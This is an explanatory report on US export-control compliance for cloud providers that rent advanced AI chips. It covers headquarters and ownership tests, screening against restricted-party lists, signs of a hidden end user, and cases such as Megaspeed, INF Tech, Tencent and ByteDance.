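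Control is harder to establish in joint ventures. If a Beijing developer and a Malaysian telecoms company each own half of a business in Kuala Lumpur, the shareholder register will not show which of them controls it. The provider needs the shareholders' agreement, which states who appoints the chief executive and who decides when the partners disagree. BIS recognized that ownership rules could disrupt legitimate partnerships. When it introduced the Affiliates Rule, it temporarily exempted many joint ventures with companies from the United States and allied countries.

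Even if the venture isn't a D:5 company, it may pass computing power to the Beijing partner. That would be indirect access under § 744.24, so the provider has to ask which partner will use the chips.

### Companies that leave China

A company can also change its result under the headquarters test by moving. When the AI agent Manus attracted worldwide attention in March 2025, its developer, Butterfly Effect, had Chinese founders and most of its staff in China. That summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of the Chinese staff. In December, Meta agreed to buy the company and said no Chinese ownership would remain after the sale. China's Ministry of Commerce announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and foreign investment.

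Before Manus moved to Singapore, it was plainly Chinese for the purposes of chip controls. Afterwards it had a good claim to be Singaporean, even though it kept the same founders and product and, until the sale, some of the same Chinese investors. Beijing evidently thought it still had authority over the company's technology. Manus relied largely on other companies' AI models, so it was not an obvious customer for a large training cluster, but a developer that trains its own models could make the same move.

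If a Chinese company moves its headquarters abroad and its managers and engineers really leave, it would be unfair to keep treating it as Chinese, and doing so would discourage others from leaving. But a developer could also rent an office in Singapore, give two executives new titles and leave its research team in Beijing. A provider can distinguish the two cases by asking where the senior staff are on the payroll, where the people who will log in to the cluster work, and who will receive the finished model. BIS could help by defining "headquarters" and treating recent moves out of D:5 countries as a warning sign.

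### Where providers can find the evidence

Public company registries are the natural starting point, but they vary in accessibility and reliability. In Singapore, anyone can buy a company's profile and see its direct shareholders. Companies also report the people who ultimately control them, but only the authorities can see that register. Britain has published the names of people with significant control since 2016, but for most of that time its registry did not verify the entries, and false ones were common. It began requiring identity verification in November 2025. Public access narrowed in the European Union after the Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that opening ownership registers to everyone violated privacy rights.

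The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands do not let the general public search for a company's owners. A provider can instead ask the customer for a certified copy of the shareholder register. Information from China can also be hard to get because several Chinese business databases restricted foreign users' access in 2023.

The United States has moved towards less disclosure. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required tens of millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. FinCEN narrowed the requirement in March 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that a final rule made the change permanent in August 2026. Companies formed in the United States no longer have to report. Certain companies formed abroad and registered to do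 business in the United States still must, but only for owners who are not US persons.

A Chinese group could therefore own a Delaware company that rents chips in Johor without appearing in FinCEN's ownership records. The Delaware company would still be a D:5 company because of its parent, but the provider would have to identify the parent some other way. Cloud providers could not search the FinCEN register even before 2025, so the greater loss is to investigators, who could have compared its records with what a customer had told its provider.

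Banks still have to identify and verify the beneficial owners of their business customers. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal to make permanent an exception that lets banks skip collecting this information again each time a customer opens another account. The law firm welcomes the proposal because it thinks asking the same customer the same questions achieves little. But a second order is a good time for a compute provider to ask again, because the new chips may take the customer over the licence threshold and its owners may have changed since the first order.

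Publicly traded companies are easier to trace because their annual reports normally give their headquarters, main subsidiaries and large shareholders. Some private companies also have a legal entity identifier, a code used in financial markets. The public database of these codes records the parent that includes the company in its accounts, which is close to what a provider needs to find the ultimate parent. But companies can leave the parent field empty for several reasons, for instance if individuals control them.

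Commercial databases combine all these sources. BIS recommended them to sellers that had to apply the Affiliates Rule, because some of the databases already calculated 50 percent ownership for sanctions. They save a lot of work on large groups but are much less useful for a private holding company in a country with a closed register, where there is no ownership data to collect. BIS acknowledged that ownership structures are opaque in some countries and that accurate data are hard to obtain, so a search that finds no Chinese owner may mean only that the database has no information about the owners.

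The provider must then ask the customer to certify its ownership. A useful certificate contains a chart of every company in the ownership chain and the percentage it holds, up to the individuals at the top, along with the location of each company's headquarters and a promise to report changes. The certificate depends on the honesty of the customer, which has the most to gain from lying. The provider can check the chart against any public registries, and a false answer gives it grounds to cancel the contract.

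In the Johor example, even a complete and truthful chart would describe only the Singapore company that signs the contract, not the client it wants the chips for.

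## Matching customers against restricted-party lists

Once a provider has the names of a customer, its owners and its directors, it can compare them with the US government's published lists of restricted parties. This check takes the least work because software does most of it in seconds. But each list has a different legal effect, and most restrict activities other than renting out computers.

### What a match means on each list

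Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, dates the Entity List to 1997, when it warned exporters about buyers that might divert goods to weapons programmes. BIS now also uses it against companies whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Recent entries typically require a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including spare parts and ordinary commercial software, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

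An Entity List entry by itself never prohibited selling computing time, because renting out chips does not transfer an item to the customer. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the list since 2019, was renting Nvidia A100 chips that it could not buy. A provider abroad now needs a licence to supply iFlytek above the § 744.24 threshold, but this is because iFlytek has its headquarters in China, not because it is on the list.

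If a customer matches a listed company, the provider generally needs a licence to send that customer proprietary US software to install, though not free software that anyone can download. BIS also treats "transactions of any nature" with listed companies as a red flag, so the provider should ask further questions before going ahead.

Being put on the Entity List hurts a compute provider far more than a tenant, because a provider has to keep buying hardware. On 23 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Megaspeed, the Singapore compute provider, and six related firms. Selling Megaspeed a US server or a replacement part now requires a licence. In the remote-access rule, BIS named Entity List designation among the penalties it would consider for foreign parties that help others evade the rule.

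BIS's Military End User List is narrower. It requires a licence for specified items going to the armed forces of China and certain other countries, or to companies that support them. The list is not exhaustive, so a seller still needs a licence if it knows that an unlisted customer is a military end user.

The Treasury's main sanctions list has the strongest effect on a cloud company. US persons may not provide services to anyone on it without authorization, so a US provider cannot rent a listed customer even a small virtual machine. The Treasury can fine a provider even if it did not know the customer was listed. A Malaysian provider is not a US person, but it can break the rules by causing an American bank to process a payment for a prohibited deal. CSE TransTel, a Singapore company, paid about $12 million in 2017 after it sent dollar payments for Iranian projects through US banks.

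One Treasury list, which includes the Chinese AI company SenseTime, only stops Americans from trading the listed companies' securities. The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" mainly restricts the Defense Department's own purchasing.

| List | What it restricts | Does it forbid renting chips to the party? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (BIS) | Items subject to the EAR | Not by itself |
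| Military End User List (BIS) | A specified set of items | Not by itself, though the separate limits on military-intelligence support may |
| Specially Designated Nationals List (Treasury) | Nearly all dealings, including services | Yes, for US persons |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (Treasury) | Trading in the company's securities | No |
| Chinese military companies list (Pentagon) | Defense Department contracts | No |

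The government also publishes a free Consolidated Screening List, a searchable file that combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments but leaves out the Pentagon's. Each result shows which list it came from, and a provider should record this, because "on a US blacklist" could refer to any list in the table.

### Cleaning up and comparing names

Companies rarely write their names exactly as they appear on a list, so screening software first puts both versions into a standard form. It converts the letters to lower case, removes punctuation and spaces, expands abbreviations such as "Int'l", and sets aside endings such as "Pte. Ltd.", which show only the company's legal form.

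It then scores how similar the two names are. One common method counts the fewest single-letter changes (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

The listed name "Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd." becomes "megaspeedinternational", which has 22 letters. Suppose three customers apply for accounts:

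| Name on the application | Standard form | Changes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega Speed Int'l Private Limited | megaspeedinternational | 0 | 100% |
| Megaspread International Ltd (an invented printing company) | megaspreadinternational | 2 | 91% |
| 7Road International Pte. Ltd. | 7roadinternational | 7 | 68% |

If the provider compares customers only with the name Megaspeed and reviews every score of 85 percent or more, it will investigate the printing company and clear 7Road International, which is Megaspeed's former name. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the list entry includes the former name as an alias, so the provider can catch 7Road International if its software also compares customers with aliases.

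The printing company scores so high partly because both names contain "International", which thousands of companies use. Better software gives common words less weight. Without that word, the company's score falls to 80 percent and it passes.

Errors in the lists are another reason not to require exact matches. In a September 2025 rule in the Federal Register, BIS corrected typographical errors in 27 existing Entity List entries, 11 of them under China.

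### Chinese names

Chinese companies are harder to match because their official names are in Chinese characters, while US lists are mostly in the Latin alphabet. For example, BIS listed the AI developer Zhipu in January 2025 as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, which is partly a transliteration (the sounds of the Chinese name written in Latin letters) and partly a translation. The company now calls itself Z.ai abroad, and it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Comparing spellings won't connect these three names, so the provider needs a list of aliases or the Chinese name from the company's registration certificate.

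A Chinese surname can have several Latin spellings. The surname 陈, for example, is usually Chen in Beijing, Chan in Hong Kong and often Tan in Singapore. Different surnames can also share a spelling, as 李 and 黎 do in pinyin, where both become Li. A provider that collects customers' names in characters as well as Latin letters can avoid many matching errors, but only where it can also find the listed party's name in characters.

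### Addresses, registration numbers and human review

When a name scores high enough, the provider compares other details. The most useful is the registration number, because a company normally keeps it when it changes its name. A provider that looked up Megaspeed's number in the Singapore registry would find that the company had been 7Road International until March 2023. Entity List entries generally give names and addresses but no registration numbers, so the provider has to use the number to find a customer's former names and screen each one.

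Addresses are weaker evidence. Liang writes that Swiftdata, Megaspeed's parent company, moved its registered office in April 2026, and that reporters who visited the new address in November found an interior design firm. A customer may therefore be connected to a listed party even if their addresses differ, and a shared address does not prove a connection because hundreds of companies may use the same registration agent's office.

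Filtering entries by country can also hide matches. "PT" at the start of a name normally indicates an Indonesian company, but BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. A provider that checked its Indonesian customers only against Indonesian entries would miss it.

If these details do not settle the matter, an employee must decide. The employee might ask the customer for a registration certificate or search for its website and directors. They should record why the provider accepted or refused the customer. The software can then suppress the same false alarm until the customer's details or the list entry changes.

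Providers also have to repeat the screening, because a customer can be added to a list years after it signs a contract. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions agreed to a deal in January 2024. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that under the deal, Megaspeed would rent computing power to Alibaba. Apex paid a deposit of up to $474 million that June, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). BIS did not add Apex and Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

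### Why most alarms are false

Restricted parties are so rare among cloud customers that even a good screening system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 50 are on a list. Its software detects 95 percent of the restricted customers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others:

- True matches: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
- False alarms: 99,950 × 0.02 = 1,999

Screening flags about 48 real matches and some 2,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 43 is correct. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the provider needs about 510 hours, or three months of one employee's time. After dismissing dozens of false matches, a tired reviewer may well dismiss a real one too.

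The provider could lower its similarity threshold to catch more of the restricted customers, but it would get more false alarms. Extra identifiers help more. Suppose it adds a check of registration details that 95 percent of the true matches pass and only 5 percent of the false ones do:

- True matches remaining: 47.5 × 0.95 ≈ 45
- False alarms remaining: 1,999 × 0.05 ≈ 100

Now almost one alarm in three is correct, but two or three more restricted customers are missed, for example because an address is outdated. The provider can miss fewer by later reviewing customers that don't match on the second check, instead of clearing them automatically.

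This calculation assumes that the second check is independent of the first, which is often too optimistic. Companies with "Beijing" in their names tend to have Beijing addresses, so comparing cities does little to tell them apart. Comparing registration numbers avoids this problem because they are unrelated to company names.

For chip controls, the provider can also concentrate on its large customers. If 200 of the 100,000 customers rent at least a tenth of the licence threshold, and 10 of those 200 are on a list, the original software produces 9 or 10 true matches and about 4 false alarms. A US provider still has to screen the other 99,800 for the Treasury's sanctions, which apply however little computing power a customer rents.

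The 95 percent detection rate applies only to parties that are on a list and use a recognizable name. If a listed company orders through an unlisted one, the software has nothing to match.

### Which Chinese AI companies are on the Entity List

The Entity List covers China's AI industry unevenly. BIS added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying their research helped modernize China's military. Zhipu replied that the listing would not substantially affect its business, and it has continued to release competitive models.

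In March 2025, BIS listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server and cloud group, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. It had listed the parent, Inspur Group, two years earlier. One of the six is among the world's largest server makers, and the parent's listing had not automatically applied to it.

Some of the companies with the greatest demand for computing power are missing:

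| Company | Entity List position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei, including its cloud business | On the list |
| SenseTime and iFlytek | On the list |
| Zhipu | On the list |
| Inspur | Parent and several subsidiaries on the list |
| Alibaba | Parent not on the list; Singapore subsidiary Apex is |
| DeepSeek | Approved for listing, but apparently never added |
| ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Moonshot AI | No known entry for the parent companies |

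An interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). The panel made its decision in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). A provider that searched the lists for DeepSeek in mid-2026 would therefore have found no match, even though US security officials had already agreed to restrict the company.

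A match on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" does not prohibit a rental, but it is a good reason to ask about military work before signing one. The Defense Department added Alibaba and the car maker BYD to the list in June 2026 (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). Baidu is also on it, and both Alibaba and Baidu reject the label (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

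### A list test and a headquarters test

Suppose DeepSeek applies in its own name to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor. The provider finds no match on the Entity List, but it needs a licence under the headquarters test because DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. The same test would apply to any of the tens of millions of companies in China, including one that registered yesterday. BIS does not have to discover the company first, investigate it, or weigh the diplomatic consequences of naming it.

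The headquarters test also covered Apex, because its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. From 19 November 2026, § 744.24 required a provider to have a licence to supply Apex above the threshold. BIS added Apex to the Entity List four days later.

However, lists are much easier to use than the headquarters test, because the government has already investigated the company and published its name, whereas a provider applying the test may have to trace a chain of holding companies. A list can also be more precise, since it can restrict a company for what it has done without restricting others headquartered in the same country. But the government's investigations take time. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS listed the company, and ordinary compute providers had no access to Nvidia's list.

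BIS can also add a company anywhere in the world to the Entity List, whereas § 744.24 covers only D:5 companies. A listed Turkish company with a Turkish parent and no Chinese client would need a licence to buy even one H100, but it could rent 10,000 of them from a provider in Norway without triggering § 744.24.

BIS could close this gap by extending § 744.24 to listed parties. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, already includes tests for both whether a remote user is a listed party and where it is headquartered.

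## Finding the company that really uses the chips

Searching a list or tracing a parent company helps only if the provider has the name of the company that will use the chips. In the Johor example, the provider has only the name of a Singapore company acting for someone else.

### Why the account holder may not be the user

A company may have ordinary commercial reasons to rent chips that another will use. Resellers get a discount for buying in bulk, and they usually keep their customer lists from the provider, which could otherwise approach the customers directly. A tenant may also sublet. AI companies often reserve capacity long before they need it, and one that runs short of money may let another company take over the rest of its contract. In that case, everything the tenant told the provider at signing may have been true.

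In a corporate group, one affiliate often signs the contract while engineers at another use the chips. A provider may also build a cluster for a single client, buying the hardware only after the client has promised to rent it.

| Arrangement | What the provider normally sees | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | One large account, the reseller's payments, how hard each server works | The reseller's customers, and whether several of them belong to one company |
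| Sublease | The original tenant's file, and perhaps new logins or a change in workload | The agreement between the tenant and the new user |
| Affiliate | The subsidiary that signs, and sometimes a parent that pays or guarantees the bill | Which company in the group runs the work and keeps the model |
| Cluster built for one client | The client's technical demands, its deposit and usually its name | What the client does with the chips, and for whom |

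A provider that builds a cluster for one client tends to know that client well, but the chip maker and the server vendor may know only that a data center in Malaysia has placed a large order.

A provider may also help hide the real user. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that a Beijing company had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data center through its Singapore subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more thoroughly, the data center asked the company to rent through a Malaysian entity instead. The data center knew who its tenant was, and the new paperwork made it harder for anyone else to find out.

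### Payments, contract terms and technical requirements

A provider that does not know who is using its chips can start by checking who pays for them. If the bank transfer comes from a company that is not on the contract, the provider can investigate that company as the possible user. But this can be innocent, since many corporate groups pay all their bills through one finance subsidiary, and a leasing company or an investor may pay for a start-up. A payment from the account holder is only weak evidence that the account holder is the user, because another company can send it the money first.

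The size and length of the contract are easier to judge. An eight-month-old company with no evident business is unlikely to have earned the millions of dollars it costs to rent 1,000 H100s for a year, so somebody else must be supplying the money. That could be a hidden client, but venture capital funds also give young AI companies far larger sums to spend on chips.

A large prepayment is weaker evidence than it looks. Data-center companies often ask for one, because they have to buy the hardware before they earn anything from it.

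The provider can also notice who specifies the hardware. A company that plans to train a model has preferences about the network between the servers, the storage and the order in which racks come online. A broker usually has to ask its client about these, and the provider's engineers may end up speaking to people from a company that nobody has mentioned. This evidence is not conclusive, because many customers hire consultants to write their specifications and others simply order Nvidia's standard design.

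### Logins, repairs, network traffic and electricity

Once the cluster is running, the provider can record the network addresses from which people administer it. Repeated logins from an office network in Beijing are good evidence of a Chinese user, though the Malaysian bank in the Johor example might have hired a contractor there. Logins from Singapore are poor evidence of a Singaporean user, because many companies route all their staff through a single office connection, and an engineer in another country could appear to be in Singapore. Login times do not help locate the users of a Johor cluster among Malaysia, Singapore and China, because the three countries share a time zone.

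Repairs may be more revealing. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate, a 1,000-chip cluster would be interrupted roughly every two days. Someone has to report the faults, so over a year the provider's technicians will exchange many messages with whoever runs the machines. An intermediary can pass the messages on, but it needs its own engineers to do that well.

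A cloud provider can learn more from network traffic when a customer runs a finished service than when it trains a model. A cluster that runs a chatbot sends out answers all day, and the provider can look up who owns the IP addresses that receive them. Those addresses may belong to a delivery network that serves thousands of companies, but the provider has months to look.

Training needs little contact with the outside once the data are in place. The result is also small. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and at one byte each the file is about 671 gigabytes. On a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it takes

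671 × 8 ÷ 10 ≈ 537 seconds, or nine minutes.

Encryption normally hides the contents, so the provider sees a nine-minute transfer among many others. The provider may not see the training data arrive at all. For example, the Beijing company in the Journal's report sent four engineers to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives.

Electricity use is the hardest of these signals to fake, because working chips draw power. It can also help distinguish training a model from running a public service. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and pause together, so their power use rises and falls together, while a public service is busier when people are awake. These patterns are not conclusive, because a provider may see a mixture of jobs, and a Malaysian bank's training run has the same power pattern as a Beijing developer's.

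### Combining weak signs

Several weak signs can still add up to a strong suspicion. The usual method is to start with the odds that an order has a hidden user and multiply them by a ratio for each sign:

new odds = old odds × (share of hidden-user orders with the sign ÷ share of other orders with it)

Suppose that one in ten large orders placed through middlemen is really for a D:5 company, so the odds are 1 to 9. The other figures are also invented:

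| Sign | Orders for D:5 companies | Other orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account holder is under a year old | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| It offers a large prepayment | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Engineers in China administer the cluster | 40% | 4% | 10 |

The first two signs, both available before the contract starts, together raise the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. If the provider then sees engineers in China administering the cluster, the probability rises to 77 percent. If it sees none, the probability falls only to 17 percent, because most hidden users in this example leave no such trace.

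Even 25 percent is too high, because the two signs are not independent. A young company has no credit history, so providers are more likely to demand a prepayment from it whoever its client is. Multiplying the two ratios therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

BIS has not said what percentage counts as the "high probability" that amounts to knowledge under the EAR. A provider would struggle to defend doing nothing until its estimate passed 50 percent, because at 25 percent it can already take the obvious step of asking for the client's name and papers. The signs are most useful for deciding which customers to ask and whether to believe their answers.

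### The warning signs BIS published

BIS set out its own signs in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it issued on 13 May of that year with its statement on model training. It wrote the guidance mainly for companies that sell chips and servers. Of its 11 new "red flags", these bear most directly on data centers and their tenants:

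- The seller cannot find out where the chips will be installed, or whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
- A compute provider does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Most of BIS's other warning signs suggest a front company. They include a home address for an order too large for personal use, little or no online presence, differences between the English and foreign-language versions of a website, an end user whose address is a law firm or virtual office, and an address close to that of a listed party. BIS also warned about customers that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or had bought many more since.

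The purchase-history flag catches many honest companies, because the boom in AI computing began at about the same time as the controls. BIS's suggestion that sellers check whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022 has the same weakness. It can also miss an older company that changes its business, such as Megaspeed, which dates from 2015.

The red flag about Chinese users was stranger, because in May 2025 a provider in Malaysia could lawfully rent chips to most Chinese companies, and an honest provider that did so could not give the confirmation. BIS also suggested that sellers ask such providers to attest that they were not supplying chips for training models on behalf of D:5 companies. A red flag requires a seller to ask more questions, but not to refuse the sale. Here the seller had to ask whether the model was for weapons or military intelligence, and anyone who could answer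 was two companies away.

BIS advised sellers to visit data centers or use independent auditors, and to look more closely at any data center able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. With a quarter more for cooling and other equipment, 10 megawatts is enough for about 6,300 H100s. A provider now crosses the § 744.24 threshold with less than an eighth as many, and a cluster just above the threshold needs only about 1.2 megawatts. A seller that still uses 10 megawatts as its cutoff for asking questions will overlook many data centers that could need a licence.

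BIS's later warnings have been more about ownership than use, such as the one in the suspended Affiliates Rule about a minority stake held by a listed company. The May 2025 flags remain its most detailed public advice on spotting a hidden user, and many of them also apply to tenants. The Singapore company in the Johor example is new, has untraceable owners and has not named its client, so a provider applying the guidance to its own customers would have at least three reasons to stop and ask questions.

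### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed is the best documented and most disputed of the real cases. Investigators have to separate the question of who used its chips remotely from whether any of the hardware went to China.

Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Republican senator Cotton (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023, according to a letter on Megaspeed's website. Megaspeed has seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

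Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They include $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The suppliers included Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, the Chinese group on the Entity List. Some of the largest transactions were with Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. The entries include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems (Nvidia's chip generation after the H100).

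Dividing the sums by the number of systems is instructive:

- Deposit: $2.12 billion ÷ 615 ≈ $3.45 million per system
- Order: $1.52 billion ÷ 440 ≈ $3.45 million per system

The deposit seems to have covered the full price of the hardware. Judging by that price, each system was probably a rack of 72 chips, so the 440 systems would have contained nearly 32,000. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex was formally renting. But a tenant that advances the full cost of the machines looks much like a buyer, which matters to the dispute over whether the 2023 headquarters test already covered clusters bought for a Chinese tenant.

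Outsiders could find part of this arrangement in corporate filings. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) cites filings in which Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, gave Apex a legal claim over its assets as security. A vendor that checked them could have learned that an Alibaba company was financing its customer, but not who was going to use the chips. The internal records do not identify the end users either. They also do not show whether Chinese companies logged in, or show any hardware reaching China.

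Megaspeed therefore knew that its customer was an Alibaba company. If Alibaba's engineers in China used the chips remotely to train ordinary commercial models, the rental was lawful at the time, but sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. Public debate has often confused the two. In his letter, Cotton called the case a diversion of chips to China, but according to the Reuters reporter Cherney's summary, the New York Times report behind the letter described chips in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely.

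A site's power supply is better evidence about smuggling than a customer's name. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. If the 440 systems are 72-chip racks, they need about 120 kilowatts each, or about 53 megawatts in total before cooling. An inspector can check whether a site has that much power. A shortfall does not prove smuggling, because a company may store racks while it waits for a building, but the owner should be able to show where they are.

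US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 they inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local authorities and interviewed Huang. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating whether Megaspeed and others made false declarations when they bought servers. It complained in November 2026 that the United States had given it only "limited" help. When BIS listed Megaspeed and Apex that month, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that either had broken the rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no authority has publicly found a violation.

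By then the case had become a political scandal that also involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned and returned 11 days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal described a simpler chain in November 2025. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, which built them into 32 racks and sold the racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat put them in a data center in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. At 72 chips to a rack, the cluster has 2,304 Blackwell chips.

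Indosat had lined up INF Tech as the customer before it bought the servers, so it didn't need to study login records to find out who would use the chips. INF Tech wanted the chips for work on finance and drug discovery, and said it did no military research.

The arrangement was lawful on those facts. Aivres is an American company, and Inspur's minority stake did not bring it under the Entity List. Indosat is not a D:5 company, so neither the shipment nor the rental needed a licence unless the work had a forbidden purpose, such as military intelligence. The contract named INF Tech, but Indosat had little beyond the company's word to judge whether its research might also help the Chinese military.

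US authorities have announced no penalty against Indosat or INF Tech over the deal. The same transaction would now require a licence for two reasons: the servers are going to Indonesia, and the tenant is Chinese. Each chip has a TPP of about 36,000, which puts the cluster at nearly seven times the § 744.24 threshold. The cluster and its cooling would need less than 5 megawatts, which by itself is below the level at which BIS advised extra scrutiny in 2025.

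### Tencent in Japan

Datasection, a listed company in Tokyo, sold data analysis to marketers before moving into AI data centers. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was the main user of Datasection's roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips. Tencent had obtained the capacity through a third company, under a contract worth more than $1 billion.

Datasection's announcements did not name Tencent, but it is hard to believe that Datasection did not know Tencent was the user. A provider normally checks that a user can pay before committing that much money to hardware for it, and an intermediary with no comparable business of its own would not have been enough assurance of payment. Still, the public evidence of what Datasection knew is less direct than in Indosat's case.

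The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, but the listing did not forbid the rental. The EAR did not forbid it either, unless it was for a prohibited purpose, and no public penalty followed. Japan is not one of the five countries with a destination requirement, so whether a shipment to Datasection now needs a licence depends entirely on someone identifying the user. A cluster of 15,000 such chips is about 45 times the § 744.24 threshold.

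### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance's plans in Malaysia were larger still. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian compute provider, intended to install about 500 Blackwell systems there for ByteDance. The systems would contain about 36,000 chips and cost more than $2.5 billion.

Here the provider, Aolani, was planning its purchases around a Chinese client, ByteDance. In March 2026, Aolani could buy the systems and rent them out without a licence, provided that it was not itself a D:5 company and the work had no forbidden purpose. The government responded by changing the law, and since 19 November any systems still to be delivered need a licence to enter Malaysia. Aolani also needs a licence to serve ByteDance at that scale, about 108 times the threshold, unless the chips are only for recommender systems. ByteDance reportedly wanted them for AI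 research and development, which would not qualify for that exception.

### In how many cases was the user hidden?

| Case | Chain of companies | Chips | Did the provider know the user? | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Aivres and other suppliers → Megaspeed → Apex (Alibaba) | Perhaps 32,000 in one order | It knew Apex; the final user is not public | US and Singapore investigations; Entity List |
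| INF Tech | Nvidia → Aivres → Indosat → INF Tech | 2,304 | Yes | No announced penalty |
| Tencent | Datasection → a third company → Tencent | About 15,000 | Almost certainly | No announced penalty |
| ByteDance | Aolani → ByteDance | About 36,000 planned | Yes | No announced penalty |

Indosat and Aolani knew who their Chinese users were, and Datasection very probably did too. Megaspeed knew which group it was dealing with, although the records don't confirm the last step. No public evidence shows that a tenant deceived the provider about its identity in any of the four cases. As far as anyone has shown, the remote use was also lawful in all four, and the serious allegation against Megaspeed is about where its hardware went.

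Better customer identification would therefore have changed little. Indosat already knew that INF Tech was a Shanghai company, and it could have signed the contract even after a perfect check. The information was missing further up the supply chain, where a vendor or BIS might not learn about the tenant until a newspaper reported it.

Four cases are a small sample, though, and a biased one, because reporters find tenants that leave behind contracts, filings and employees willing to talk. A company that rented 800 chips through two middlemen and told nobody would not be in the table. The cases show that in much of the largest business the provider knew who the tenant was, but they don't show how common hidden tenants are.

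They also come from a time when a Chinese company had little reason to hide from its provider. Hiding gained it nothing under the EAR, and a false statement could lose it a contract. Since November 2026, an honest answer can lead to a months-long wait for a licence or to a refusal. Some tenants will therefore conceal what INF Tech could state openly, and some providers will avoid asking about it.

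Identification should therefore work best at first on contracts that providers signed before the rule. Providers already have most of these customers' names, and they need licences by February to keep serving their large Chinese tenants. With new customers, providers will depend much more on payments, engineers and login records, because a tenant that would need a licence now has a reason to give someone else's name.

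## Enforcing checks on providers outside the United States

The provider in the Johor example is a Malaysian company with no office in the United States. BIS cannot search its premises or compel it to hand over customer files, so it relies on its authority over the chips, which the provider bought from an American supplier and will eventually have to replace.

### Why US law follows the chips

A chip subject to the EAR normally stays subject to them after a lawful sale. Anyone who reexports it, or transfers it to a new use or user within a foreign country, must follow US rules, whatever their nationality. A company in Tokyo that assigns 1,000 H100s to a developer in Beijing therefore has the same duty under § 744.24 as a company in Johor that does so.

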